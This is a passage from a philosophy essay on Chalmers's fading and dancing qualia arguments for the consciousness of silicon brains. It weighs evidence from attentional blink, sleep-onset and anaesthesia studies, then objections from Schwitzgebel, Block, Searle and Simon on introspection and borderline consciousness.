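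*Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reports that a model with no separate category for guesses accounts for the answers of 112 people in four kinds of task, including the attentional blink. The model takes into account how similar different answers look. To most people, blue and green both look very different from red, so someone with a very weak impression of red will choose among such colours almost at random. The mixture analysis counts these answers as pure guesses. Widely scattered answers could therefore come from people who always see a little, so they don't prove that people sometimes see nothing.

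The attentional blink may not be a single effect. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* finds that the blink impairs both detecting that a target appeared and identifying which target it was, and that the two impairments are associated with different brain signals. A person could therefore lose one ability more than the other and be left with something like a brief glimpse.

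A better scale might not settle the matter. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that someone who reports a brief glimpse may be only partly conscious of the image, or fully conscious of a poor image. Current methods can't distinguish these cases. Graded ratings are therefore compatible with the view that there is always a definite answer to whether someone is having any experience at all.

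### Falling asleep

These experiments test people's awareness of one word or sound while they are awake throughout. Falling asleep is closer to Joe's supposed decline, because it affects everything a person experiences. Drowsiness is also the everyday example of experience fading, so it is natural to expect the brain to change smoothly as a person falls asleep.

In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper change. They analysed EEG recordings from 1,011 people, whose average age was 69. For every six seconds of recording, they calculated 47 features, such as the strength of different brain rhythms. They treated each feature as a dimension of a space and measured how far the brain was from its state at the onset of sleep, which they called the *sleep distance*. They dated sleep onset from the first continuous minute of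 the second stage of sleep.

On average, the sleep distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep onset, then dropped abruptly in the last few minutes. A curve based on a fold bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears, fitted the average closely (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). Its tipping point came 4.5 minutes before sleep onset. The curve fitted individuals less closely, with an average *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.69 among the 603 people who slept steadily after sleep onset and whose recordings it could fit.

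Many processes produce a steep curve, so the fit alone doesn't establish a fold. Li and colleagues also found *critical slowing down*. As the tray in the earlier example tilts and the dip becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return after each small push. A brain close to a fold should also take longer to recover from small disturbances, and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely. The recordings showed this increasing resemblance about four minutes before the usual sleep scores began to rise. There is also a plausible mechanism for a fold, because groups of cells that promote waking and groups that promote sleep inhibit each other, so the more active group suppresses the other.

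These findings don't show that experience stops at the tipping point. At that point, 94 per cent of the participants still counted as awake on standard clinical criteria. The back of the brain reached its tipping point about 27 seconds before the front, so no single moment marked the change for the whole brain. People also often report dreams when woken, so falling asleep need not end experience.

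The change is also abrupt only compared with a whole evening. The brain passes through intermediate states for several minutes, long enough for a person to notice she is getting drowsy. Falling asleep could therefore involve both a fold in brain activity and gradually fading experience. Unlike Joe, though, a drowsy person answers slowly, loses track of the conversation and eventually stops talking.

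### Waking at a lower dose

A fold should produce hysteresis. To detect it, researchers need to follow the change in both directions, so watching people fall asleep isn't enough. Anaesthetists can follow both by raising the dose of a drug and then lowering it.

In *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, Friedman and colleagues (2010) found that flies and mice woke from anaesthesia at lower doses than those needed to put them under. They attribute this to *neural inertia*, a tendency of the nervous system to resist changes between the two states. *The Inert Brain* explains that, because of this inertia, the same individual may be awake or anaesthetized at some intermediate doses, depending on which state came before.

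A simpler explanation to rule out is the time a drug takes to pass between the blood and the brain. Suppose the drug level in the blood rises and later falls by 0.1 units a minute, the level in the brain lags five minutes behind, and a patient always loses or regains consciousness when the brain level passes 2.5. She will lose consciousness when the blood level is 3.0 and regain it when the blood level is 2.0. These different blood levels look like hysteresis, even though the brain level is the same both times.

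Friedman and colleagues argue that the drug's movement through the body can't fully account for their results. Their best evidence is that single mutations affecting sleep and waking widened or collapsed the gap between the two doses, without any obvious effect on how the animals absorbed, distributed or broke down the drug.

Reviewers disagree about how firmly studies have established neural inertia in people. *Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* says that Warnaby and colleagues demonstrated it. They found that the slow brain waves of anaesthesia persisted during recovery even after the drug had fallen to very low levels. A German review, *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia*, also says that people regain consciousness at much lower drug concentrations than they lose it at, and adds that the movement of the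 drug is probably not the only cause. But *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* reports that human findings vary across studies of behaviour, brain scans and EEG. The effect is therefore less certain in people than in flies and mice, where it is well supported.

That study reports that neural inertia in individual mice also weakens with time. A stable state should last until something disturbs it, so if inertia faded completely at a constant dose, a slow adjustment in the brain might explain the findings better than two stable states. But random disturbances that occasionally push the brain from one state to the other could produce a similar decline, so the weakening doesn't rule out a fold.

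Population data can also hide abrupt changes. If ten mice each lose consciousness suddenly, but at ten different doses, the share still awake falls by only 10 per cent at a time. *Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* reports recordings from individual brains, in which consciousness was lost at a higher anaesthetic concentration than the one at which it returned. A measure of activity in the circuits between the thalamus and the cortex also changed more slowly during recovery than during loss of consciousness.

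In most of this research, "unconscious" means that an animal or patient has stopped responding. *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia* (Sanders and Maze, 2013) distinguishes unresponsiveness from unconsciousness, disconnection (being unaware of one's surroundings) and amnesia. A patient who doesn't respond may be dreaming, or may be aware of the operation and forget it afterwards. Hysteresis in responding is therefore only indirect evidence of hysteresis in experience.

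### Repeating the experiments on Joe and Robot

Suppose Sergent and colleagues could test every system in the replacement series. If the chips reproduced even the neurons' random variation, Joe and Robot would show ignition on the same trials as Dave, give the same audibility ratings, and mention the sound just as often when asked what was on their minds. Scalp electrodes might pick up different electrical fields from silicon, but the pattern of signalling would be the same. If experience faded or stopped somewhere along the series, these measurements would not show where.

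The main obstacle to using the brain evidence against Chalmers is that the brain works differently when someone misses a vowel, falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia, whereas gradual replacement leaves ignition and everything else about its workings intact. If the global workspace theory is right, and experience requires only that information spreads through the network in the right way, then Robot has experience.

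The experiments weaken Chalmers's intuition that a tiny physical difference could not separate a rich experience from none. When a vowel is barely loud enough to hear, random brain activity seems to determine whether a person notices it, so a tiny difference can at least separate being aware of one sound from being unaware of it. But the tiny difference does this by setting off a large change in activity across her cortex, and replacing a neuron would not set off such a change.

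## Whether experience could change without being noticed

Chalmers thinks we can rule out fading without an experiment, because Joe would have to be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.

### Joe's mistake

Chalmers doesn't claim to know what fading would be like. The pale pink is only an example, and Joe's whole visual field might instead have darkened almost to black. But in any case of fading, his experiences must lose their brightness before they vanish, and he must lose some of the distinctions that Dave experiences. If the brightness and the distinctions all stayed intact until a single step and then vanished, experience would end suddenly instead of fading.

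The lost distinctions make Joe's mistake especially strange. Suppose Dave can arrange twenty pieces of red cloth from lightest to darkest. Joe can do it too, because his brain sends the same signals to his hands. If you ask him how, he says that each piece looks slightly darker than the last, though most look the same pale pink to him. He can't discover his mistake by checking more carefully, since every check turns out as it would for Dave.

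Joe is sincere when he says he sees twenty shades of red. If a judgment is a state that plays a certain role in reasoning and speech, he judges that he sees them, just as Dave does. Chalmers finds it less troubling that Robot makes the same false claims, because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong", whereas Joe is conscious.

Chalmers's case against fading therefore has three premises:

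1. A conscious being that has the necessary concepts, reasons normally and pays attention is generally right about its own experience.
2. Joe has the concepts, reasons normally and pays attention, because he is a functional isomorph of Dave.
3. If Joe's experience had faded, he would be wrong about nearly all of it.

It follows that Joe's experience has very probably not faded. The mention of concepts is there because a baby may feel pain without being able to form any judgment about it. The word "generally" allows for ordinary slips, such as mistaking an itch for a tickle.

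### The evidence that people are right about their experience

Chalmers presents the first premise as an observed fact about conscious beings, not a truth of logic. In the familiar cases where experience fades or is poorer, function changes too. People falling asleep don't believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog experiences colour less richly than a person does and is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe would be the first known case in which experience faded while function stayed the same.

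However, all the familiar cases involve living brains. Experience might depend only on functional organization, or it might depend on functional organization carried out by neurons. On either hypothesis, we would expect a drowsy person to give dull reports and a dog to confuse some colours. Because this evidence is equally likely on both hypotheses, it gives someone who is undecided no reason to prefer either. Chalmers can say that his generalization is simpler because it doesn't mention neurons. That is a reasonable consideration, but it is much weaker than a large number of observations would be.

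People may also judge their own experience less reliably than the premise implies. Some say they feel their shoes all day, while others say they feel them only when they think about their feet. Unless their experiences really differ this much, some of them are wrong about a large part of their experience. But anyone can attend to their feet and better judge what they feel there at that moment, while Joe can never improve his judgments by attending to the uniforms.

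Mogensen raises a related problem, based on the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's view that feedback within small regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. People may be unable to report this local activity, so healthy people might have experiences that they can't introspect. That would weaken the general link between experience and judgment. But it wouldn't be an example of Joe's mistake, because these people would experience more than they report, while Joe experiences less.

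### Searle's trapped patient

Unlike Joe, Searle's patient is right about his experience. He is amazed to hear his own voice describe a red object and wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he has lost control of his behaviour.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support these new thoughts. When half the neurons are gone, the other half still fire exactly as they do in Dave, where they help to support thoughts such as "Nice basketball game". If the patient is now thinking "I can't see anything", something must support that thought. The remaining neurons are doing nothing new, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the thought. It would have to come from the combination of neurons and silicon, even though combining them changes no signal. Chalmers thinks this is possible only under a very strong form of dualism, on which beliefs can change without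 any change in how the brain works.

Chalmers accepts that it might "just seem plausible" that replacing neurons with silicon could turn a few experiences from red to blue. Changing the belief "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" is a far larger change. The rule linking brains to beliefs would have to match an organization with enjoyment when it is made of neurons and with despair when it is made partly of silicon.

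Chalmers's reply seems right, even though what a thought is about may depend on more than the neurons involved. Many philosophers accept that two people with identical brains could think about different things if their surroundings differed, so perhaps the same neurons could support a different thought when chips surround them. But Searle needs the replacement to produce the *true* belief that the patient is going blind, together with amazement and a desire to cry out. Amazement normally distracts people and leaves a memory, but the patient's attention never wavers. If surgeons replaced the chips with his neurons in the same states, he would remember only a pleasant afternoon at the game. Anyone who accepts fading qualia should therefore accept that Joe is mistaken.

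In another of Searle's cases, the chips gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers points out that this patient is no longer a functional isomorph of Dave, so organizational invariance doesn't apply to him.

### The audience problem

Eric Schwitzgebel argues, in his blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), that Chalmers's argument can't persuade the people it is for, who are unsure whether a silicon brain could be conscious. They don't take Robot's word that it sees vivid red, since if they did, they wouldn't need an argument. But Chalmers asks them to believe Joe when he says the same thing.

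The problem is clearest for neighbouring systems in the series. Suppose a doubter thinks that if Robot has no experience, a system with 61 per cent chips has none either, but a system with 60 per cent chips might still have a little. The doubter distrusts the 61 per cent system's reports for the same reason as Robot's. It is then hard to see why the doubter should trust the 60 per cent system's reports, since the two brains are nearly the same. We could extend our trust in Dave's reports to Robot's, or our distrust of Robot's reports to Dave's, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer either.

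Chalmers could answer that the system with 60 per cent chips is conscious, and that his premise covers only conscious beings. But its faint experience can't make its judgments more accurate, because all its signals would be the same with vivid experience or with none. Claiming that introspection is infallible doesn't help either, because a doubter who accepts this will say that Robot only seems to introspect, and will then wonder whether Joe really does.

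Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe's mistake would come about. He imagines a single part of the brain, the Introspection Module, that sends queries to other parts. To check for a red experience, it queries the visual areas at the back of the brain and forms a judgment from their reply. If chips have replaced the visual areas, they send the reply that the neurons would have sent, so the module reports vivid red whether or not any experience is present. He calls this a cartoon model, but any real process of introspection would also receive the same signals as before. We should therefore *expect* Joe to be wrong if his experience has faded.

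A reader's comment under Mogensen's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests the reply that introspection responds only to functional details that Dave and Robot share, so a reason to distrust Joe's reports seems to be a reason to distrust Dave's too. This resembles Shanahan's point about Tononi and his simulated twin.

Schwitzgebel compares introspection to vision. If you look at a green tree in good light, you can trust your eyes. If someone swaps in a red tree and a device that turns red light into green, you will make a mistake, but this doesn't make your ordinary vision unreliable. Similarly, Dave's introspection could be reliable in a living brain even though the same process would mislead Joe.

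Whether the comparison works depends on what the doubter thinks experience is. The green tree causes the green light, and if Dave's experience of red is a pattern of activity in his neurons, it likewise causes the signal his introspection receives. In Joe, activity in the chips causes that signal instead, so the doubter can explain why Dave is right and Joe is wrong. But if experience is non-physical and has no effect on the brain, it doesn't cause the signal in Dave either, and it starts to look like luck that he is right. The audience problem is therefore most serious for Chalmers when the doubter holds that experience is a biological process.

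Schwitzgebel grants that treating Dave, Joe and Robot alike would be more elegant. He has separately argued for a similar conclusion on the grounds that, if the universe contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, humans would be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material for experience. His only objection is that Joe's case gives people who suspect nature is inelegant in this respect no reason to change their minds.

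### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using gradual replacement as an actual test of whether a given kind of chip can support conscious experience. In her *Chip Test*, surgeons replace small parts of a person's brain with chips of that kind, and the person checks whether any experience is missing. If the person loses part of their experience with every version of the chip the surgeons try, that is evidence that chips of that kind can't support it.

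Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that this test and another of Schneider's also have an audience problem, because anyone who doubts silicon consciousness enough to want a test should, for similar reasons, doubt that passing it establishes consciousness.

With perfect chips, we know before the surgery that the person will report no change, whether or not the chips support experience, so the report can't help us decide whether they do. Imperfect chips could lead to a different report. But if someone says that the left side of the scene has disappeared, the chips may only have failed to pass on visual information, as a damaged nerve would. That would be a reason to improve the chips, but it wouldn't be evidence that silicon can't support experience.

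### Whether Joe is unimpaired

Ned Block denies that Joe is unimpaired just because he reasons as well as Dave. In a 2023 book that Mogensen and Schwitzgebel both discuss, Block argues that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, and that this is naturally described as a functional disorder. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as Dave's because the two are functional isomorphs. Block replies that this begs the question by assuming that only a difference in functional organization could count as a disorder. In his view, experience, and therefore successful introspection, also depends on biology.

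A car's fuel gauge shows why they disagree. Suppose someone drains the tank and fits a small box that sends the gauge the signal for a full tank. The needle, the wiring and the dial all work as they did before, and nobody examining them would find a fault. But the gauge no longer does its job of showing how much fuel is in the tank.

No reading of "unimpaired" makes Chalmers's first premise both well supported for partly silicon brains and obviously applicable to Joe. If the word means that the parts of the mind interact as they do in a healthy person, then Joe is unimpaired, but the evidence for the premise comes entirely from people whose brains are made of neurons, and Block can refuse to extend it to Joe. If it means that introspection works correctly, the premise is close to a truism, but Joe is unimpaired only if his experience hasn't faded, which is what Chalmers is trying to prove.

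In a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes, Block also observes that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". This helps Chalmers less than it seems to, because nobody has met a person whose brain is half silicon. Similarly, someone who had seen only unmodified cars would have no precedent for a gauge that was wrong in this way.

Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a clearer and firmer account of how well people can introspect. But he finds Joe's case intuitively bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument. A repair could leave out the word "unimpaired" and say that someone with sound judgment isn't this wrong about their own experience. That wouldn't beg the question, but a doubter could still ask for evidence from a brain that wasn't entirely biological.

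### Blind patients who say they can see

Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with *Anton syndrome* have gone blind, typically through damage to the visual areas of the brain, but insist that they can see. They may describe a room in detail and get it wrong. They probably have no visual experience, although they still hear, feel and think.

They closely resemble one version of Joe. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision first. If experience requires living neurons, and each sense depends on its own part of the brain, Joe would now have no visual experience but would still hear the crowd and smell the food. He would go on describing the red and yellow uniforms. Mogensen says Chalmers therefore needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is so much harder to accept than a condition that some people actually have.

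Chalmers answers that patients who deny their blindness aren't fully rational. Once a disorder damages the processes that form beliefs, he writes, "anything goes", and a patient might equally believe that he is Napoleon. Joe has no such disorder. He talks sensibly, his beliefs fit together, and he doesn't invent stories to cover gaps. Chalmers claims only that nobody could be massively wrong about their experience while their mind was working normally.

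This answer succeeds against the simplest form of the objection. Patients with Anton syndrome walk into furniture and can't say how many fingers a doctor is holding up, so the syndrome doesn't show that experience can disappear while function stays the same. Some also show signs of knowing implicitly that they are blind.

But the comparison also makes Joe's mistake look more reasonable than theirs. The patients have constant evidence that they can't see, and it takes a disorder to explain why they ignore it. Joe has no such evidence, because he still catches the ball he reaches for and his friends agree with the colours he names. If people with a disorder can overlook the absence of all visual experience despite so many clues, it is less surprising that someone without one could overlook it when there are no clues.

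Philosophers have compared these patients with *zombies*, imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do but have no experience. In *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, Macpherson (2010) considers both, using a model from a debate about perception. Disjunctivists hold that seeing something and hallucinating it differ substantially, even if the person can't tell them apart. If introspection works in a similar way, Dave and Joe could both judge that they see red and yet be in different kinds of state. Dave's judgment would make him aware of his experience, while Joe's would only seem to. That would explain how Dave can know something about himself that Joe can't, but it wouldn't tell us whether we are like Dave or like Joe.

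### The Dancing Qualia argument

Experience might change in kind instead of growing weaker as Joe's does, so that someone with a silicon brain would see blue where someone with a living brain sees red. Chalmers can't rule this out by asking what people with partly silicon brains would experience. One of them might see purple, but purple can be as vivid as red, and two shades of red could still look like two different shades of purple. These people would be right to say that their experience was intense and full of distinctions, so they wouldn't be making Joe's mistake.

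This is why Chalmers needs the dancing qualia argument. It begins by dividing the replacement into ten segments, each covering a tenth of the brain. The whole series changes red into blue, and the two colours are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them. For example, if red is at 0 on a scale and blue is at 100, and a person who experienced two colours in turn would notice any difference of 5 or more, then ten unnoticeable changes would add up to less than 50. At least one segment must therefore make a noticeable difference.

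Chalmers supposes for simplicity that he is one of the two systems at the ends of that segment, and he calls the other Bill. When they look at a red apple, Chalmers sees red and Bill sees blue. They differ only in one part of the brain, which is neural in Chalmers and silicon in Bill. He then imagines surgeons installing a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in his own head as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Both circuits always receive the same input, so their states stay in step, but only one at a time can affect the rest of the brain.

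Before the surgeons flip the switch, Chalmers sees red, because the backup circuit isn't doing anything. Afterwards, his brain works just as Bill's does, except for an idle neural circuit left over, so he should see blue. If the surgeons flip the switch back and forth, his experience of the apple alternates between red and blue.

But Chalmers doesn't notice. The rest of his brain receives the same signals in both positions, so he can't flinch, exclaim or even lose his train of thought. He can stare at the apple, knowing what the surgeons are doing, and still sincerely say that its colour hasn't changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, and thinks we should conclude instead that the silicon circuit produces the same red as the neural one.

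The argument also works against a Robot with no experience, since some segment on the way to Robot must make vivid experience noticeably fainter. The switch would then make the basketball game alternate between vivid and dull. But failing to notice this is strange only if the person is conscious in both switch positions. Mogensen points out that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If so, people don't notice the gaps because they aren't conscious during them. A switch that turned experience off completely and then back on might go unnoticed for the same reason.

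Chalmers adds that if experience could change with the material while function stayed the same, it might be changing all the time. The molecules in our neurons constantly move and are replaced, and natural selection wouldn't keep a feature constant if it didn't affect function. We assume that our experiences of colour aren't switching back and forth now because we think we would notice, but someone who believes experience can change without being noticed has given up that assumption. They could answer that replacing some molecules of a living cell with others of the same kind is less drastic than replacing the cell with silicon. Chalmers says that function provides the only principled way to separate changes that affect experience from those that don't, but someone who thinks experience is a biological process would draw the line around living tissue.

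### Gaps in the argument

Chalmers acknowledges several cases that his argument doesn't cover. Suppose silicon shifted red by only 40 points on the same scale. If the shift were spread evenly over ten segments, each switch would change red by 4 points, which the person wouldn't notice even in ordinary circumstances. Larger segments would make smaller total shifts noticeable, but if the switch replaced half the brain, one could say that it created a new person, who wouldn't notice a change from someone else's experience. Chalmers thinks that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, so one switch could replace that whole area and produce the entire shift at once.

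The argument also doesn't directly cover a silicon brain that runs much faster or slower than a neural one, since neither could use a circuit from the other without adjustment. It doesn't cover parts of experience that a person isn't attending to, either. An opponent could say that colours at the edge of the visual field depend on what the brain is made of while those at the centre don't, but then a colour might have to change whenever someone turned their attention to it. Chalmers regards these possibilities as coherent but arbitrary.

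In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, a speculative preprint about consciousness and quantum mechanics, Brownstein (2025) suggests that a physical state might have either all of its qualia or none, which would rule out partial changes. But Brownstein makes an exception for replacing brain regions with chips, so the suggestion doesn't settle what would happen to Joe or Bill.

Aides objects that the switch might be noticeable. If brains are partly random, two circuits with the same organization will drift into slightly different states, so switching between them might produce a pattern of signals that neither would produce alone. Similarly, if a program uses random numbers to generate a film, two runs might look equally normal, but a film that alternated between their frames could flicker.

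This may be true, but the person would notice a mismatch between signals, not the difference between red and blue. Switching between two *neural* circuits whose activity had diverged would cause the same flicker. If the surgeons waited a minute and flipped the switch only once, there might be nothing to notice beyond the brain's usual noise.

### Missing a change and misjudging the present

People can miss large changes in what they see. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, describes a street scene on a monitor in which a car changes from red to green. Viewers often don't notice the change if it happens while the screen flickers or their eyes move. Psychologists call this *change blindness*. Frankish asks whether the viewer's qualia changed when the car's color did.

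If viewers in change blindness experiments do experience the change they fail to notice, then people can miss a striking change in their own experience. But a viewer who misses a change to a car may not have been attending to the car, and will probably see the difference once someone points it out. Chalmers's principle is only that people can notice significant changes in their experience when they are rational and paying attention. His subject is staring at an apple, and would not notice the change even with a hint. Change blindness makes it less surprising that a change in experience can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that a rational person who is paying attention could be unable to notice one, which is what Chalmers finds incredible.

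Schwitzgebel gives the same explanation here as he did for Joe. If the new circuit sends the Introspection Module the signals that normally indicate red, the module will keep reporting red. If the surgeons instead replace the module itself, the experience could change without the person having any concept or memory that would register the change. He compares this to seeing a shade of maroon, blinking, and seeing a slightly different one. Most people wouldn't notice, because their memory for colour isn't that precise. He accepts that red and blue differ far more than two maroons do, but thinks the explanation is similar.

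Chalmers says that surgeons could in principle perform the experiment on him, but that there would be no point because we already know he would report that the apple stayed red. He expects he would also become even more convinced that experience depends on functional organization. He grants that this wouldn't be proof but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But as with the Chip Test, he would say the same thing whether or not his experience had changed, so an onlooker would learn nothing from his report, and making it would give Chalmers no good reason to become more convinced.

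Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument because the change is immediate and happens while the person is paying attention. Mogensen says Chalmers later changed his mind, citing a note in Chalmers's 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness*, but doesn't give Chalmers's reason.

One reason to prefer the fading argument is that it depends less on memory. To notice that an apple has turned from red to blue, a person has to compare the present colour with a remembered one. The rest of the brain is receiving the same signals now as when it stored that memory, so the person notices no difference. Someone could miss the change this way and still be right about how vivid and varied their experience is at each moment. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing *while he describes it*, which a bad memory doesn't explain.

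If the switch dulls experience instead of changing its colour, the person makes the same mistake as Joe and calls a faint pink vivid while looking at it. An opponent who can explain Joe's mistake can explain this one too, and the speed of the change makes little difference. The person's judgment after the switch depends on the signals reaching the rest of the brain, which are the same whether the surgeons took a second or a year to replace the circuit.

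## Whether the presence of experience has borderline cases

Joe can be wrong about how vivid his experience is only if he definitely has some. Philosophers disagree about whether every creature, at every moment, either definitely has experience or definitely lacks it. Those who think this is always so usually say that an in-between case is impossible to imagine. Their opponents reply that brains, embryos and species all change by degrees, so no change in nature seems sharp enough to mark the boundary.

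### Dim experiences and borderline ones

When a tone slowly fades to silence, you still definitely hear it while it is faint, but near the end you may be unable to tell whether you are hearing anything. You might then be having a very faint experience, or none, without knowing which. In a borderline case, by contrast, there would be no definite answer to whether you were having an experience.

In 1996, the philosopher of mind Michael Tye used the example of the fading tone to argue that consciousness could be vague. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, reports that Tye has since rejected the example. Tye now thinks that the listener consciously hears throughout, and that she hears silence at the end.

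Experiences can also have vague *contents*. You can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, but picturing her is definitely an experience. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), adds that it may be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. The person is still definitely having an experience.

Simon compares experience to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives out any light. He accepts that experience varies in intensity, and denies only that "this creature is having an experience" can be partly true. If *r* again measures how rich a system's experience is, Simon can allow *r* to take any value from 0 to 1, as long as there is always a definite answer to whether *r* is above 0. Evidence for Lee's view that experience comes in degrees therefore doesn't show that experience has borderline cases.

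For a borderline Joe, unlike one who sees pale pink, there would be no definite answer to whether he saw anything at all.

Real people might sometimes be in a similar position with a single image. Most people consciously see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a mask, but miss one shown for 30. Schwitzgebel suggests that for durations in between, people's experience of some pictures might be borderline, for instance if they can report a picture when prompted in one way but not another. He admits that each picture might instead be either definitely experienced or definitely not.

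### Trying to imagine a half-something

We can imagine that a garden snail has some dull flow of experience, or that it has none. If we try to imagine something in between, we imagine a very dim experience, which is still an experience. As Schwitzgebel puts the thought, "A half-something is already a something."

In 2009 he argued that consciousness had to be vague, because a newly fertilized egg has no experience, a two-year-old has some, and he found it hard to believe that experience appeared suddenly in between. Yet he couldn't make sense of a vague case, and suspected that something was wrong with his concept of consciousness.

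By 2023 he thought that we were asking the wrong thing of our imagination. We want to know what a borderline state would be like, but a borderline state isn't definitely like anything. This is like refusing to believe in a shade on the edge of green until someone matches it to a sample of definite green. He also compares us to a schoolchild who rejects the square root of −1 because nobody can hold that many pebbles. The child is right that the number doesn't count pebbles, but the mathematics is consistent.

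A review of Tye's 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reaches a similar conclusion using Thomas Nagel's account of imagination. Nagel observed that we imagine someone's experience sympathetically by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If the experience is borderline, a state that resembles it will be borderline too, so our success in imagining it will be borderline at best. We can also imagine a creature from the outside, and the reviewer sees no obvious obstacle to imagining a borderline case that way.

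These replies remove the evidence against borderline cases that our failure to imagine them seemed to provide. We can't imagine dreamless sleep from the inside either, because there is nothing it is like, yet nobody concludes that people always dream when they sleep. But explaining this failure doesn't give us evidence *for* borderline cases, and Schwitzgebel concedes that he can say little about what they are. If we knew that a certain theory of consciousness was true, we could describe a brain that half met its conditions, and he thinks borderline cases would gradually seem less strange.

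### What it takes to have a vague concept

Antony based an argument about concepts on this failure of imagination. His *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* sets out four conditions for conceiving borderline cases and argues that "conscious state" can't meet all of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the central idea, anyone who fully understands a vague word can imagine a series in which some feature changes gradually until the word no longer applies. For "bald", that feature is the amount of hair.

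Antony finds nothing that relates to "conscious" as amount of hair relates to "bald". Having more or less of a point of view can't fill this role, because a creature with any point of view is already conscious. The number of connections in a brain can't fill it either. People who disagree about whether the mind is physical share the same concept of consciousness, so no physical feature can be part of that concept.

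Simon shares Antony's conclusion but thinks this argument fails. He says Antony's conditions, taken literally, are too weak, because the mere existence of everything in the series would satisfy them. Read more strictly, as Antony seems to intend, they might imply that "bald" isn't vague. Simon also points out that someone could hold that consciousness requires a complex system by definition, but still find it conceivable that a complex system lacks consciousness. Complexity would then be a feature that could vary along the series.

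Schwitzgebel replies that we may not fully understand our concept of consciousness. People in 1500 had concepts of gold and life that picked out real things, though they knew little about either. They might have thought that lead shaded into gold and that everything was either alive or not. Both beliefs would have proved wrong, because gold is sharply different from lead and some cases of life are unclear. Antony allows that this concept could change in the same way, so he and Schwitzgebel disagree less than they seem to.

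Another objection to borderline consciousness is that all definitely conscious states seem equally far from the border of consciousness, whereas one bald man can be closer to the border of baldness than another. Schwitzgebel answers that cars, buses and bicycles all seem to be vehicles in the full sense, yet there are still borderline vehicles, such as a piece of cardboard used as a sledge.

### Simon's argument from zombies

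Simon's own argument uses zombies, which for him are physically identical to people and don't merely behave like them. It has four premises:

1. Every borderline case of a word fits some description that shows a fully competent speaker what makes it borderline.
2. Zombies are conceivable. Purely physical information, even together with all the rules for using our words, doesn't let us rule out that everything is definitely a zombie.
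3. If a physical description showed that something was a borderline case of "phenomenally conscious", it would let us rule that out, because a borderline case isn't definitely a zombie.
4. No other kind of description shows that something is a borderline case either.

It follows that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon calls the first premise the *Positive Characterization Thesis*. For example, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches is a borderline case of "tall" among European men of ordinary size, and his height shows why. Describing him as a "borderline case of 'tall'" doesn't count as a positive characterization, because it doesn't show what makes him borderline.

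Simon supports the thesis by distinguishing vagueness from other kinds of indeterminacy. Even if, as Saul Kripke once suggested, nothing settles exactly which operation "plus" refers to, we still wouldn't call "plus" vague. His explanation is that competent speakers can be sensitive to vagueness, as when they hesitate to call a 5-foot-10 man "tall", but couldn't be sensitive to whatever was unsettled about "plus". He thinks the rules that make such hesitation appropriate are part of what makes a case borderline.

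The second and third premises imply that no physical description can show that someone is a borderline case. Suppose we have a complete list of Joe's neurons and chips. If the list showed that Joe was borderline, anyone who read it and knew the rules of the language could conclude that he wasn't definitely a zombie. But if zombies are conceivable, we can conceive of a definite zombie that fits the list exactly. The same goes for a physical description of someone falling asleep, or of a signal that reaches nearly enough of the brain to count as widely shared.

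For the fourth premise, Simon goes through the remaining candidates. Some are merely described as borderline. Others move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a creature definitely either feels pain or feels nothing, and it is vague whether it feels pain. Then it is vague whether it has experience, but we now need an example of such a creature. Still others, such as Tye's fading tone, are compatible with a sharp boundary whose position we don't know. Simon admits that he has no general proof that the list is complete.

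He allows one exception, which depends on *Russellian monism*. This is the view that physics describes only matter's structure and behavior, and that matter also has an inner nature that would explain consciousness if we understood it. If this view is right, future concepts of that inner nature might let us describe borderline cases.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, accept that zombies are conceivable, so the argument depends heavily on its first premise. Simon supports that premise with words like "tall" and "rich", for which we know roughly which facts matter. But he also says that "phenomenally conscious" is extraordinary because so few rules connect it to physical descriptions. It is therefore the term for which we have the least reason to trust a generalization from the others. Schwitzgebel accordingly objects that Simon moves too quickly from our inability to characterize borderline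 cases to the conclusion that they probably don't exist.

A sharp boundary would be just as hard to show. A competent speaker could not tell from any list of neurons and chips that replacing one more neuron would end Joe's last trace of experience. Simon can answer that vagueness depends on the rules of usage in a way that a sharp boundary doesn't. But he must then explain what makes the word pick out one exact boundary among many similar ones, and he acknowledges that his argument gives materialists no way to select it.

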